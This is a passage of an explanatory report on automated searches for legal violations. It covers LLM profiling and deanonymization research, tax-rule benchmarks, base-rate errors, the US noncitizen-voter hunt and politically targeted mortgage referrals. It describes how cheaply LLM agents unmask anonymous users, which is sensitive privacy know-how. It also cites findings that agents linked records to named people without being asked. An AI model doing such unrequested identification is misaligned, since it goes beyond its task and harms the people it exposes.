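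Testing whether the algorithm works would require comparing how often police find drugs or smuggled people in the cars it flags with how often they find them in similar cars stopped at random. Arrests alone don't show that the algorithm works, because officers who search enough cars will find something in a few of them.

OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the Border Patrol hid some of its cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and could also use plate data from other police forces and private companies. The programme has run under presidents of both parties. Some members of Congress doubt that it is legal, which depends partly on how the law protects location data. Officials may also be starting to use other kinds of record to choose which drivers to stop. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a September 2026 Military.com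 report that a Homeland Security programme analyses Americans' finances to flag drivers for traffic stops.

### Who has to explain a discrepancy

In the three programmes that did the most harm to people who had done nothing wrong, officials misread a gap in the records or an old entry as evidence against somebody:

| Programme | What officials relied on | What they often missed | What the person had to do |
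|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A year's income, spread evenly | When she had earned it | Find payslips, sometimes years old |
| Child Benefit | A flight out and no flight back | A return by ferry or road, or a cancelled trip | Send tickets, bank statements and letters |
| Student records check | An entry in a police database | That the case had been dropped | Notice the termination, then hire a lawyer |

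The missing information was usually easy for the agency to obtain. An employer could have told the Australian government when someone had worked. HMRC already had the payroll records, and Patel's police record showed that his case had been dismissed. But checking thousands of cases takes staff, and each agency could act without checking. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, but an office that pays a benefit or controls an immigration record can often act first and leave the person to show that it was wrong.

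Even a weak lead can harm an innocent person. A parent who is slow to answer letters or has thrown away her tickets may be recorded as a case of fraud or error. The agency then counts her case as a success, which makes the check seem more accurate than it is. People with little money, poor English or no fixed address are probably the least able to reply in time, and many of them depend on the benefits these programmes examine.

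Cross-referencing can also clear people of suspicion. HMRC's payroll check, which compared one more file, cleared thousands of families, but the agency had stopped doing it at the start because temporary staff lacked the judgement it required. Software with that judgement could look for an innocent explanation in every case before anyone sent a letter, if the agency set it to do so.

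## What language models add when they read messages and rules

Older matching programs can compare a box on a wage form with a line on a tax return, but messages have no labelled fields to compare. Suppose the teacher who rented out her spare room texts her tenant, "Got the June money, thanks. Plumber's coming Tuesday." The word "rent" doesn't appear, so a keyword search for it would miss this message and return irrelevant ones, such as messages about renting a car.

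A language model can often work out from the surrounding messages what a payment was for, then read a tax rule and consider whether it applies. Someone searching for violations could use a model to infer facts that people never state outright and to compare their conduct with written rules, far more cheaply than by using an investigator. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and not on one person's full private correspondence.

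### Inferring facts from what people write

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could guess facts about 520 Reddit users from their 5,814 comments. The models guessed up to eight facts about each user, including age, location, occupation and income. In one example, a writer complains about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

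GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. The researchers judged the guesses against their own reading of the comments, sometimes helped by a web search, and did not ask the users, so the figure measures how often the model agreed with careful human readers. Agreement was highest for sex, at 97.8%, and was 91.5% for relationship status, which can affect a person's benefits. It was lowest, at 62.5%, for income, which a tax investigator would most want to know, though only 40 users had a usable income label.

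The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles, or 13 minutes each, and estimated that a model did the work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Removing obvious clues gave limited protection. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying locations fell from 86% to about 55% after the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes place names and other identifying details.

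Later systems collect the posts as well as read them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one that gathers a user's activity on Reddit or Twitter and builds a profile, including health conditions and relationships. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on identifying anonymous users, gives the profiling system's accuracy as 85–92%.

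### Linking anonymous accounts to names

Facts inferred from a forum account are of little use to an investigator who doesn't know whose it is. To identify the writer, people who practise open-source intelligence (OSINT) collect the small details the writer lets slip, think of who might fit them, and look for anything that rules each candidate out. Careful investigators also record where each detail came from and ask a colleague to check the conclusion. This can take hours for a single account.

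Lermen and colleagues automated the work with an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps such as web searches by itself. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and generally gave no name for the others. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct (its precision), and it correctly identified 67% of all the users (its recall). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so the main change is the cost.

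These users had chosen to publish their names, so they were probably less careful about what they posted than people who want to stay anonymous. People who write more are also easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film comments into two sets and tried to match them. When 90% of its matches were correct, the program found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

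In a larger test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the program found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compared listed facts such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

Every person in that test had an account to find. A real searcher would often look for accounts that don't exist, and each of those searches is a chance to accuse a stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. If π is the share of searches that have a right answer,

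precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*).

Here *T* is the share of findable people the program names correctly, and *W* is the share of findable people for whom it names the wrong person. *F* is the share of unfindable people for whom it names anyone.

Lermen and colleagues report that their program could still find about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a right answer. This is doubtful. With *T* at 0.09 and π at 0.0001, precision can reach 90% only if *F* is about one in a million, and the experiment had only about 5,000 unfindable people. Even if the program made no mistakes on them, *F* could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would make precision about 1.5%.

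A newer test shows how much the results depend on who is being identified. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The best five of the 15 model configurations they tested named the right person about 48% of the time. But in 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure is uncertain because the real interviews had no answer key. Most of the difference probably arises because ordinary people have less about themselves online.

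Wen and Li also had the models rate their confidence in each answer. For the six strongest configurations with web search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. This would help a searcher decide which matches to pursue, but the ratings are less reliable for some models than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high-confidence answers were right only 44% of the time.

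In one comparison, instructing models to protect privacy reduced the share of people they named from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it in its searches. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to particular people without being asked. An office worker who gives an agent a harmless task could therefore end up with a file that links an anonymous record to a name.

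### Matching conduct to rules

To find a violation, the model also has to recognise that what someone did breaks a rule. The LegalLens project tests this on text about consumer protection, privacy and employment. In *LegalLens Shared Task 2024* (Hagag, Harpaz and colleagues, 2024), 38 teams competed in two tasks. The organisers scored them by F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

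The first task was to mark the words that described the violation, the law, the offender and the victim. The best team scored 0.416 overall, but 0.63 for the violation itself. Marking even one extra word counted as a miss. In the second task, teams had to judge whether someone's account of an experience, such as an unwanted robocall, matched a known legal case. The best score was 0.853. In an earlier version of the test, described in *LegalLens* (Bernsohn, Semo and colleagues, 2024), the scores were 0.63 and 0.81.

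These results are old, and current models would probably do better. The test also differs from a search of someone's messages. The organisers used a language model to write the texts and based those for the first task on class action complaints, so nearly every text described wrongdoing. Most people's messages are about everyday matters such as dinner, work and childcare, so searching them could easily produce more false leads than real ones, as the search for double votes did.

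More recent evidence comes from SARA, a test based on nine sections of the US tax code and short invented cases. In a typical case, the model gets Alice's and Bob's earnings and whether they file their taxes together, and must calculate how much tax Alice owes. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o calculated the exact tax in 10% of cases and the newer GPT-5.1 in 82%. On yes-or-no questions about the rules, Gemini 3 Pro was right 95% of the time.

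Some models may have seen SARA's questions during training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave the models original questions mixed with close paraphrases and asked which were the originals. After allowing for guessing, they put Gemini 3 Pro's familiarity with the test at 90% or more. When they changed the figures in both the rules and the cases, GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions that required arithmetic fell from 98% to 73%. The false statements in the new questions were only 1–5% away from the right amount, which may have made them harder to reject and may explain some of the drop.

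The models did much better when ordinary software did the calculation. GPT-5 translated each case into a formal language, and a program applied rules that people had already coded. Accuracy stayed at 95% on the changed questions. A tax authority could work this way with a limited set of rules, but someone would have to code each rule first. SARA also avoids much of the difficulty of real law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that SARA's creators edited the statutes to make them self-contained and unambiguous.

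Harder questions still produce many errors. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions on US taxes, housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage rules. The researchers picked out the most difficult ones and used them to test models released up to 2025. The best score on the difficult tax calculations was 44%. Most failures were wrong answers rather than unusable output. Because these scores come from the hardest cases, they would understate accuracy on ordinary ones.

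A model has many chances to make a mistake when it calculates a whole tax return. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) counts a return as correct only if every line it checks is right. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each of 40 lines right, it would get the whole return right only 67% of the time. When a searcher compares the model's return with the one someone filed, each of the model's mistakes looks like a discrepancy.

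Deciding whether someone deserves a penalty takes judgment as well as arithmetic. PLAT, a Korean test, measures how well language models judge whether additional tax penalties were legitimate, which can mean weighing a taxpayer's responsibility against what she could reasonably have expected. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research on language models, reports that models had trouble with these questions on their own but improved significantly when they could look up relevant material or work through the case in several roles.

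### How many violations are in one drive?

Even a rule as simple as a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour. They gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Programmers who received a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed agreed with one another more, but not completely.

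Suppose, for example, that a sensor records a car's speed once a second, and the driver goes slightly over the limit three times, for 200 seconds each time. A program that treats every reading over the limit as an offence issues 600 tickets. One that treats each continuous stretch as an offence issues three, and one that allows at most one ticket per journey issues one. A program that ignores anything less than 10% over the limit, as a police officer might, issues none.

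All four programs use the same facts and speed limit. An AI system that reads rules has to make similar choices unless somebody makes them for it. If the teacher rented out her room for three summers, she might have broken the rule once, three times or once for each payment. The answer may be in a statute or court decision that the system has not read. A claim that AI found hundreds of violations by someone therefore means little unless we know how it counted them.

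### The cost of reading a year of messages

Suppose someone sends and receives 30 emails a day, averaging 200 words each, and 100 chat messages, averaging 10 words each. That makes 7,000 words a day, or about 2.6 million a year. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A year of these messages would be about 3.4 million tokens.

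Prices vary widely between models and change often, so this table assumes a low price and a high one. It also assumes an investigator who reads 250 words a minute and costs $50 an hour:

| Reader | Assumed price | Cost of reading everything once |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | $1 per million tokens | $3.40 |
| More expensive model | $10 per million tokens | $34 |
| Investigator | $50 an hour | $8,500 (170 hours) |

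On these assumptions, the models are between 250 and 2,500 times cheaper. The table leaves out the cost of the notes a model writes, which would usually be small. Reading everything ten times to check it against different sets of rules would cost between $34 and $340.

The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because no sensible investigator would read every message. She would search for names, dates and likely words, and might finish in a few days. But she would miss the text about "the June money", which a model reading everything might catch.

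Checking what the model finds could easily cost more than the reading. If it flagged 20 messages and an investigator spent an hour on each, checking them would cost $1,000. Companies and researchers are trying to automate some of this work too. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for money-laundering cases in which separate agents plan the investigation, look for suspicious activity and validate the results, under human supervision. The cost estimate also assumes that the searcher already has the messages, which the police would often need a warrant to get.

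### What the models get wrong

Models sometimes claim that a document supports something it never mentions. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a court opinion supported a claim about it. All but one were right more than 90% of the time, but they had more trouble when the opinion didn't address the claim. GLM-4.7, for example, wrongly accepted 1.2% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 9.6% of those it didn't address. This is a serious weakness in a search for violations, because a file often omits what matters most, such as whether the teacher asked an accountant about the rent.

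Models can also mistake ordinary conversation for abuse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that models detecting abusive comments online were too quick to flag ones that addressed another person as "you". People constantly write "you" in private messages, so a model searching those messages for threats or harassment might make this mistake even more often.

Jokes and sarcasm are a similar risk, but none of these legal tests measures how often a model mistakes a joke for a confession. If a man gets a bonus and texts his brother, "Robbed a bank, drinks are on me", a current model would probably recognize the joke. "I never declare the eBay stuff lol" is harder, and even a human stranger might not know whether he meant it. The person in the cost estimate has 36,500 chat messages a year, so a model that misread one in a thousand as an admission would produce about 37 false leads a year.

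Legal errors can come from outdated information as well as poor reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that a model's built-in knowledge does not keep up with changes in the law, though a system that looks up current rules can reduce the problem. A model searching old messages also needs the law as it stood when the person acted. If the tax exemption for letting a room had since fallen, a model using today's limit might accuse the teacher of breaking a rule that did not yet apply.

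A model may also dismiss evidence that its answer is wrong. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in their interviews with false ones, the models' average accuracy halved, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and continued. In a search for violations, the same mistake could leave a stranger's record in someone's file.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, measured a similar failure in tax cases. They took cases from SARA and added a sentence that contradicted one of the facts. A case might say that a married couple filed their taxes separately and also that they filed jointly. Four of the six models had come within 10% of the right amount on about 90% or more of the original cases. On the contradictory cases, these four gave the original answer 63–76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. The models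 could give only a number or no answer, so they could not add a warning.

The same models caught 75–83% of the contradictions when Sadowski and Chudziak asked them only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent. A searcher could easily add such a check. It would still miss about a fifth of the contradictions, and perhaps more in real messages, because the test cases were only a few sentences long, while a year of someone's messages runs to millions of words.

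## From a match to a violation that can be proved

Suppose a program reads the teacher's bank statements and flags three payments of $900 from a man she isn't related to. None of the money appears on her tax return. An investigator has to confirm that the account is hers and that the money was rent, which might take one phone call to the tenant.

To convict her of tax evasion, American prosecutors would also have to prove that she acted wilfully. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that someone who honestly misunderstands tax law does not act wilfully, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. If the teacher sincerely believed that a summer's rent didn't count as income, she still owes the tax but isn't guilty of evading it. Her bank statements can't prove what she believed, so investigators would have to search her messages, ask her accountant or get her to talk.

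Some offences require less proof of intent. To convict a noncitizen of voting in a federal election, some American courts have required proof only that he meant to vote, not that he knew he wasn't allowed to. Falsely claiming citizenship in order to register is a separate crime, which does require that he knew the claim was false.

Many false-statement offences also require the lie to be material, meaning that it could have influenced the recipient's decision. A false promise to live in a house can change the interest rate on the mortgage, but a wrong middle initial probably can't.

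The offence must also be recent enough to charge. Prosecutors have five years to charge most federal crimes and six for tax evasion. An older violation can still lead to a new charge if the person denies it on an official form. RedState's *Trump’s DOJ Brings 63 Election Crime Cases to the Forefront* (2026), a conservative commentary, describes six green card holders in California who allegedly registered or voted unlawfully and later denied ever registering when they applied for citizenship. Prosecutors charged them over the denials.

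At trial, a prosecutor can't rely on a program's match score. She needs the records themselves and usually someone who can vouch for them, in person or in writing. The judge may exclude evidence that the police found through an unlawful search.

### When most flags are false

All this checking takes people's time, and when a violation is rare, investigators spend most of that time on people who haven't committed it. Bayes' rule gives the precision of such a search:

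precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of violators that the test flags, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it flags.

One example is a search for noncitizens who have registered to vote. Thrush, Barrett and colleagues reported in *Administration targets noncitizen voting, despite finding it rare* that officials had checked 49.5 million voter registrations and referred about 10,000, or 0.02%, for investigation. Some of those referrals will have been mistakes, so the true base rate is probably lower.

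At that rate, a million registered voters would include 200 violators. Suppose a test flags 95% of them, or 190. The table shows how the result depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,800:

| Share of eligible voters wrongly flagged | Eligible voters flagged | Violators flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 190 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 190 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 66% |
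| 0.001% | 10 | 190 | 95% |

The test in the first row correctly clears 99% of eligible voters, but 98% of the people it flags are innocent. Precision drops further if violators are rarer. In Axios' *ICE obtains local voter files* (2026), a Texas county official said he had seen two cases of noncitizen voting in four years among more than 150,000 voters. At that rate, about one flag in 800 would be correct, though he could count only the cases he knew about.

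If officers do a second check on everyone flagged in the first row, and they keep 95% of the violators and wrongly keep 5% of the others, precision rises from 2% to 27%. But this assumes that the officers make different mistakes from the program. If the program flagged a woman because an old file lists her as a foreigner, an officer who consults the same file will probably repeat the error.

Searching one person's records for any violation causes a similar problem. Suppose a woman has kept all 500 rules that a program checks, and the program has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging her for each. It will produce five false leads on average. If the errors are independent, more than 99% of people who had kept all 500 rules would have at least one false lead.

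### The search for noncitizen voters

The American search for noncitizen voters is unusually well documented. *Trump Failed to Prove His Own Noncitizen Voter Fraud Conspiracy* (Mannix, 2026) explains that most states ask people registering to vote to declare that they are citizens, often by ticking a box, but don't ask for proof. President Trump has long claimed that large numbers of noncitizens vote. Since 2025 his administration has looked for them by comparing voter files with immigration records.

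Much of the work fell to Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE that normally pursues drug cartels and traffickers. *Inside Trump's failed hunt for noncitizen voters*, a ProPublica investigation by Elkind, Fifield and colleagues (2026), reports that the effort started in July 2025, when an HSI agent proposed running public voter lists through the agency's databases. Public lists leave out Social Security numbers, and staff at HSI's Innovation Lab expected an "ungodly" number of false matches.

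Another team tried it anyway on an old New Jersey list. According to a former official, the team reported 5,000 "high-confidence illegal voters" in a single county. The head of a group of local election officials called this impossibly high. New Jersey later disclosed that a mistake involving its motor vehicle agency had registered 6,600 noncitizens, fewer than 400 of whom had voted.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Democracy Forward released internal HSI reports that it had obtained through a lawsuit. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* gives most of the counts in this table, and Elkind and colleagues report those for Minnesota and Ohio. The rows describe separate efforts, some of which may overlap, so they don't form successive stages of one search:

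| Effort | Starting point | Outcome | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files from the Justice Department | About 50.6 million records | HSI was still processing them | Late May |
| Voter files from other sources | About 48.4 million records | The Innovation Lab was adding other data | Late May |
| Records from the citizenship agency, USCIS | 26,563 prioritised records | HSI had processed 2,290 and sent 1,586 leads to field offices | June 1 |
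| HSI voter fraud cases | 418 cases opened | HSI had not referred 318 for prosecution | May 25 |
| Minnesota | About 130 people whose records investigators subpoenaed | One referral for prosecution | Late March |
| Ohio | More than 1,000 possible noncitizens | Two referrals and no charges | May |

HSI sent the names from 1,586 of the 2,290 processed records, or 69%, to its field offices to investigate. These referrals do not establish violations, and Biometric Update's *U.S. voter investigations combined identity data with election enforcement* warns against reading the figure as a match rate. Some of the 318 unreferred cases may also have been active.

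According to Elkind and colleagues' analysis, prosecutors nationwide received fewer than 150 referrals of alleged noncitizen voters between January 2025 and May 2026. They had charged 41 people and won 14 convictions or guilty pleas.

The Minnesota figure comes from Joe Teirab, second-in-command at the state's federal prosecutor's office and a former Republican candidate for Congress. A Justice Department official had told him that his office couldn't decline these cases without approval from above. In March 2026 the official demanded a progress report within hours. Teirab replied that the effort was "dysfunctional" and agents kept arriving without any knowledge of the investigation.

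The leads failed for several reasons. In Stearns County, Minnesota, agents subpoenaed the voting histories of 13 people, only six of whom lived there. Elsewhere, agents found people who had never voted. Some were on the voter roll, as the match indicated, but hadn't lied to get there. They had disclosed that they weren't citizens, and officials had registered them anyway.

Large early totals have repeatedly shrunk. Texas announced 1,930 "potential noncitizen" voters in 2024, but by the following summer this had led to investigations of just over 100 (OPB, 2025). IBTimes UK's *'We Will Find You'* reports that Homeland Security first flagged nearly 16,000 possible noncitizens in Nevada and later identified only 185 potential matches. The department has conceded that its totals were too high (OPB, *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*, 2026).

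These results don't show exactly how many noncitizens vote. Teirab's complaints suggest that inexperienced agents may have mishandled some good leads. But state audits have also found that noncitizen voting is very rare, and a search for something so rare would produce mostly false leads even with excellent agents.

### Twelve minutes per voter

In August 2026 Homeland Security moved officers from USCIS onto what it called the Unlawful Voter Initiative. An anonymous whistleblower said each officer had to review at least five people an hour and 40 a day, which left twelve minutes to decide whether someone was a citizen, according to WYSO's *Federal agents may have broken state laws in voter fraud hunt* (2026). Training took about an hour and 45 minutes. Biometric Update reports that officers didn't always know where information had come from, and that one trainer called the process "supplemental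 magic".

The whistleblower also claimed that officers might have had to impersonate voters, or falsely claim to have their permission, to see voting histories on state websites. If so, the officers may have committed thousands of violations themselves while searching for minor ones.

The department replied that its staff worked "diligently and professionally" and that there was "no quota on criminality", but did not deny having a quota for reviews. Even at 40 a day, one officer would need 255 working days to get through the 10,188 flags in the first row of the earlier table.

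HSI agents visited people's homes to follow up on the resulting leads. On October 21 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled that the operation probably violated the Voting Rights Act by intimidating citizens who help others vote. Freedom Bunker's *High Likelihood Of Error* (2026) quotes her finding that mistakes were likely "even under the best conditions", because no federal database records the citizenship of everyone in the country.

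Nicolas Bartell, a USCIS official, had told her that staff reviewed every record by hand before passing it on. KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a "low possibility" of mistaking citizens for foreigners but thought the need to enforce the law outweighed it. Nobody outside the department can easily judge how low that possibility is. According to AlterNet's *Inside the 'boogeyman' myth driving Trump's sweeping federal crackdown*, the department did not respond when asked how many of the voters it had flagged turned out to be citizens.

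The judge's order was fairly narrow. In nine states, it barred field operations aimed at people agents knew or should have suspected were citizens, and operations based only on USCIS matches that nobody had investigated further. CBS News' *Judge rules against DHS's policy of knocking on doors* notes that the judge did not find it unlawful to investigate illegal voting. Atkins (2026) reported in *Split Full 9th Circ. Backs Block On ICE Voter Fraud Probe* that the full Ninth Circuit appeals court left the order in force on October 30, with seven judges dissenting. The order expired when the polls closed on November 3.

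### The rise in charges before the election

Prosecutors charged far more people that autumn. On November 2, the day before the midterm elections, the Justice Department (2026) announced cases involving 63 people. *US takes mass action on election related crimes ahead of midterms* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the department said it had charged 195 noncitizens in the previous nine weeks, and 239 people with offences related to voting fraud since the administration took office. That leaves about 44 people charged in the 19 months before those nine weeks. By comparison, the Heritage Foundation's database lists 24 cases of noncitizen voting from 2003 to 2023.

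The poor results up to May therefore don't establish the most such a search could achieve. But the administration had also assigned more people to the work and made it a higher priority. Elkind and colleagues report that federal prosecutors previously didn't charge most noncitizens who hadn't understood that they couldn't vote, but now charge some of them. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed, or how many of the 195 cases began with a computer match.

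Charges are also weaker evidence than convictions. In one Florida case, prosecutors charged a Ukrainian mother and daughter who had voted in 2024. The mother told investigators she thought a green card entitled her to vote, and both pleaded not guilty. In California, a grand jury indicted ten people on November 4, but the allegations remain unproven, according to IBTimes UK's *Ten Alleged Noncitizens Charged in Latest Wave of California Election Fraud Prosecutions*.

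### Comparing signatures with AI

A search can also produce false leads when it has too few records to compare. In January 2026 the FBI seized ballots from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. *FBI Has Looked at Using Questionable AI Tech to Review Signatures* (Kohler and Clark, 2026) reports that the FBI then explored using AI to compare the signatures on tens of thousands of postal ballot envelopes with those on other election documents. Internal messages suggested that the FBI was comparing each envelope with only one other signature, which experts said made discrepancies much more likely.

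People don't always sign their names the same way. Suppose a woman includes her middle initial 70% of the time. If the FBI compares the signature on her envelope with one earlier signature, there is a 42% chance that only one has the initial. With five earlier signatures, the chance that all of them differ from the one on the envelope in this way is only about 5%. Real comparisons use many more features than an initial, but they also need several examples to show how much someone's signature normally varies.

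Even a real mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, since illness or a bad pen can change a signature. The usual five-year limit for federal crimes had also expired for most conduct in the 2020 election, which would make it hard to prosecute an individual voter. One of Kohler and Clark's sources said some FBI staff pointed out the limits of signature analysis to try to resist political pressure to find fraud.

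### Evidence that helps the defence

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence in the defendant's favour. This includes exculpatory evidence, which suggests innocence, and evidence that casts doubt on a witness. Ferguson (2020) argues in *Big Data Prosecution and Brady* that the databases prosecutors now use weren't built to find such evidence. He studied mainly the Manhattan District Attorney's office, which collects information on suspects, their associates and high-crime places to decide whom to prosecute.

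For example, a witness against a defendant might belong to a rival gang, and that fact might be in the file of an unrelated case. A prosecutor could have it in her office's database without knowing it matters to the trial. Ferguson thinks this risks violating defendants' rights on a large scale. He proposes that staff mark such facts when they enter them, and that the software include a "Brady button" to search for them.

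Ferguson was writing about street crime, before language models could read whole case files. A current model could probably do much of the search he wanted. The problem would be greater with private messages, because the prosecution might hold millions of words that nobody had checked for evidence that helped the defence. A model might pick out the teacher's text about "the June money" when the same archive also held a message in which a friend assured her that small rents were tax-free. A prosecutor who asked the model only for incriminating messages would miss the friend's message. The disclosure duty also does little for people who receive a bill or lose a benefit without a criminal charge.

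### Whether AI would remove the bottleneck

AI could do much of the checking. Before an agent subpoenaed anyone in Stearns County, a program could have looked for signs that the person lived somewhere else. AI could also discard leads that are too old to prosecute, draft requests for records and note the source of each fact in a file. In Butler County, Ohio, one agent sent election officials five separate requests in two weeks. Better preparation might have avoided this.

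But Homeland Security was already using AI. Martínez-Olguín wrote that unidentified AI tools had combined voter records with other data to build profiles of individuals, which were sent to USCIS for review. The department had automated much of the search for leads and gave officers twelve minutes to check each one. Buying software doesn't guarantee useful results. Biometric Update reports that HSI spent more than $150 million on an analysis system called RAVEn before starting to shut down the system's analytical tools. Staff had largely stopped using the tools in six of the eleven field offices that inspectors examined.

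Intent would remain difficult to prove. A model might find a text in which someone admits knowing that he couldn't vote, which could be strong evidence, but most people don't write such messages. The evidence of whether a clerk told a woman to tick the citizen box, or whether she could read the form, may be two people's memories of a short conversation. An investigator has to interview them, and if they disagree at trial, a jury has to decide whom to believe.

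Few cases get that far, however, since most federal convictions come from guilty pleas. A long, well-organised file might persuade a frightened defendant to plead guilty even if she had a good defence. AI could therefore increase convictions without making intent any easier to prove in court.

### Investigations that end without a charge

An investigation can harm even people who are never charged. Missouri officials told clerks to temporarily bar people from voting if SAVE, Homeland Security's citizenship checking system, had flagged them. No one had yet verified the results. More than half of those flagged in Boone County turned out to be citizens, according to a ProPublica and Texas Tribune investigation that Raw Story republished. The Texas Tribune reports that wrongly flagged people found it jarring to have to produce citizenship papers to stay eligible to vote.

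The Los Angeles Times' *Judge limits election-related immigration stops amid broader legal war ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that in October the Justice Department sued California to make it set aside any ballots from about 20,000 people on a list of "likely noncitizens". Federal judges refused to order this. If they had agreed, any citizens on the list could have lost their votes without being suspects in a criminal case.

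Organisations can suffer in a similar way. HSI searched law enforcement and financial databases for about 41 voter registration groups in New Jersey and found nothing against them. It had also considered sending undercover agents into such groups. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), during its immigration crackdown in Minnesota the government watched left-leaning organisations, infiltrated their group chats and obtained their financial records, but never accused them of crimes.

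A mistake can also stay on file. The USCIS whistleblower warned that wrong matches could create entries in TECS, a law enforcement database that border officers consult. A citizen might clear herself with one agency and still face questions from another that relies on the old entry.

Following up on leads can also take agents' time away from other cases. In February 2026, HSI assigned dozens of leads on suspected noncitizen voters to an agent in Ohio who was leading a child sexual abuse investigation. Elkind and colleagues report that the voter leads took months, and that the agent did not make an arrest in the abuse case until May.

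## When the target is chosen before the violation

The search for noncitizen voters checked tens of millions of people for one offence. In a series of American mortgage cases that began in 2025, an official seems to have chosen the people first and then looked for violations. He reported discrepancies in the home loans of a few prominent politicians and officials, nearly all of whom had clashed with President Trump. These cases are the best documented recent example of what Jackson warned about.

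### The mortgage referrals

Bill Pulte, a Trump appointee, runs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He can't charge anyone with a crime, but he can refer people to the Justice Department for investigation. In 2025 he referred Letitia James, the New York Attorney General, who had sued Trump for fraud; Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator who had led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial; Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank; and Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman. All four denied wrongdoing.

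The accusations were mainly about how these borrowers had described their homes to lenders. Much of the evidence was ordinary paperwork, such as mortgage deeds in public county records. One person could compare two deeds in an afternoon. There is no published account of AI choosing these borrowers or finding the discrepancies. Fannie Mae announced in May 2025 that it would use software from the data company Palantir to look for mortgage fraud, but press accounts of the referrals don't link them to that software.

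### The case against Letitia James

Since Pulte's first referral, the suspected violation has changed several times while the suspect has stayed the same. The table follows CBS News' *Trump official refers New York AG Letitia James for prosecution* and earlier reporting:

| Date | Suspected violation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Describing a house in Norfolk, Virginia, as her principal home while she worked in New York | Pulte referred it, but prosecutors charged her over another house |
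| October 2025 | Renting out a different Virginia house after promising to use it as a second home | A judge dismissed the indictment and the government appealed |
| Early 2026 | Financial transactions with her hairdresser | Prosecutors in two districts opened an inquiry |
| March 2026 | False statements on two home insurance applications | Pulte referred them to prosecutors in Florida and Illinois |

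The indictment put James's gain from the mortgage at about $19,000 over the life of the loan. In November 2025 Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismissed the indictment because Lindsey Halligan, the prosecutor who had obtained it, held her post unlawfully. Halligan had been Trump's personal lawyer and had never prosecuted a case. Currie did not rule on the evidence. The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (2026) reports that James had also argued that the prosecution was vindictive, and that no court had ruled on that claim before the case ended.

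Prosecutors tried again in December, and two grand juries declined to indict her. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than a trial jury applies. Refusals used to be extremely rare. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 11 in 2010, when federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases.

The government can point out that the first grand jury did indict James. Its lawyer told the appeals court in September 2026 that judges should respect that decision, according to The Daily Beast's *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump’s Beauty Queen Prosecutor*. Foretek (2026) reported in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment had doomed the case. Together, the grand juries' decisions suggest that the evidence of fraud was weak, though they can't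 establish what James intended when she signed.

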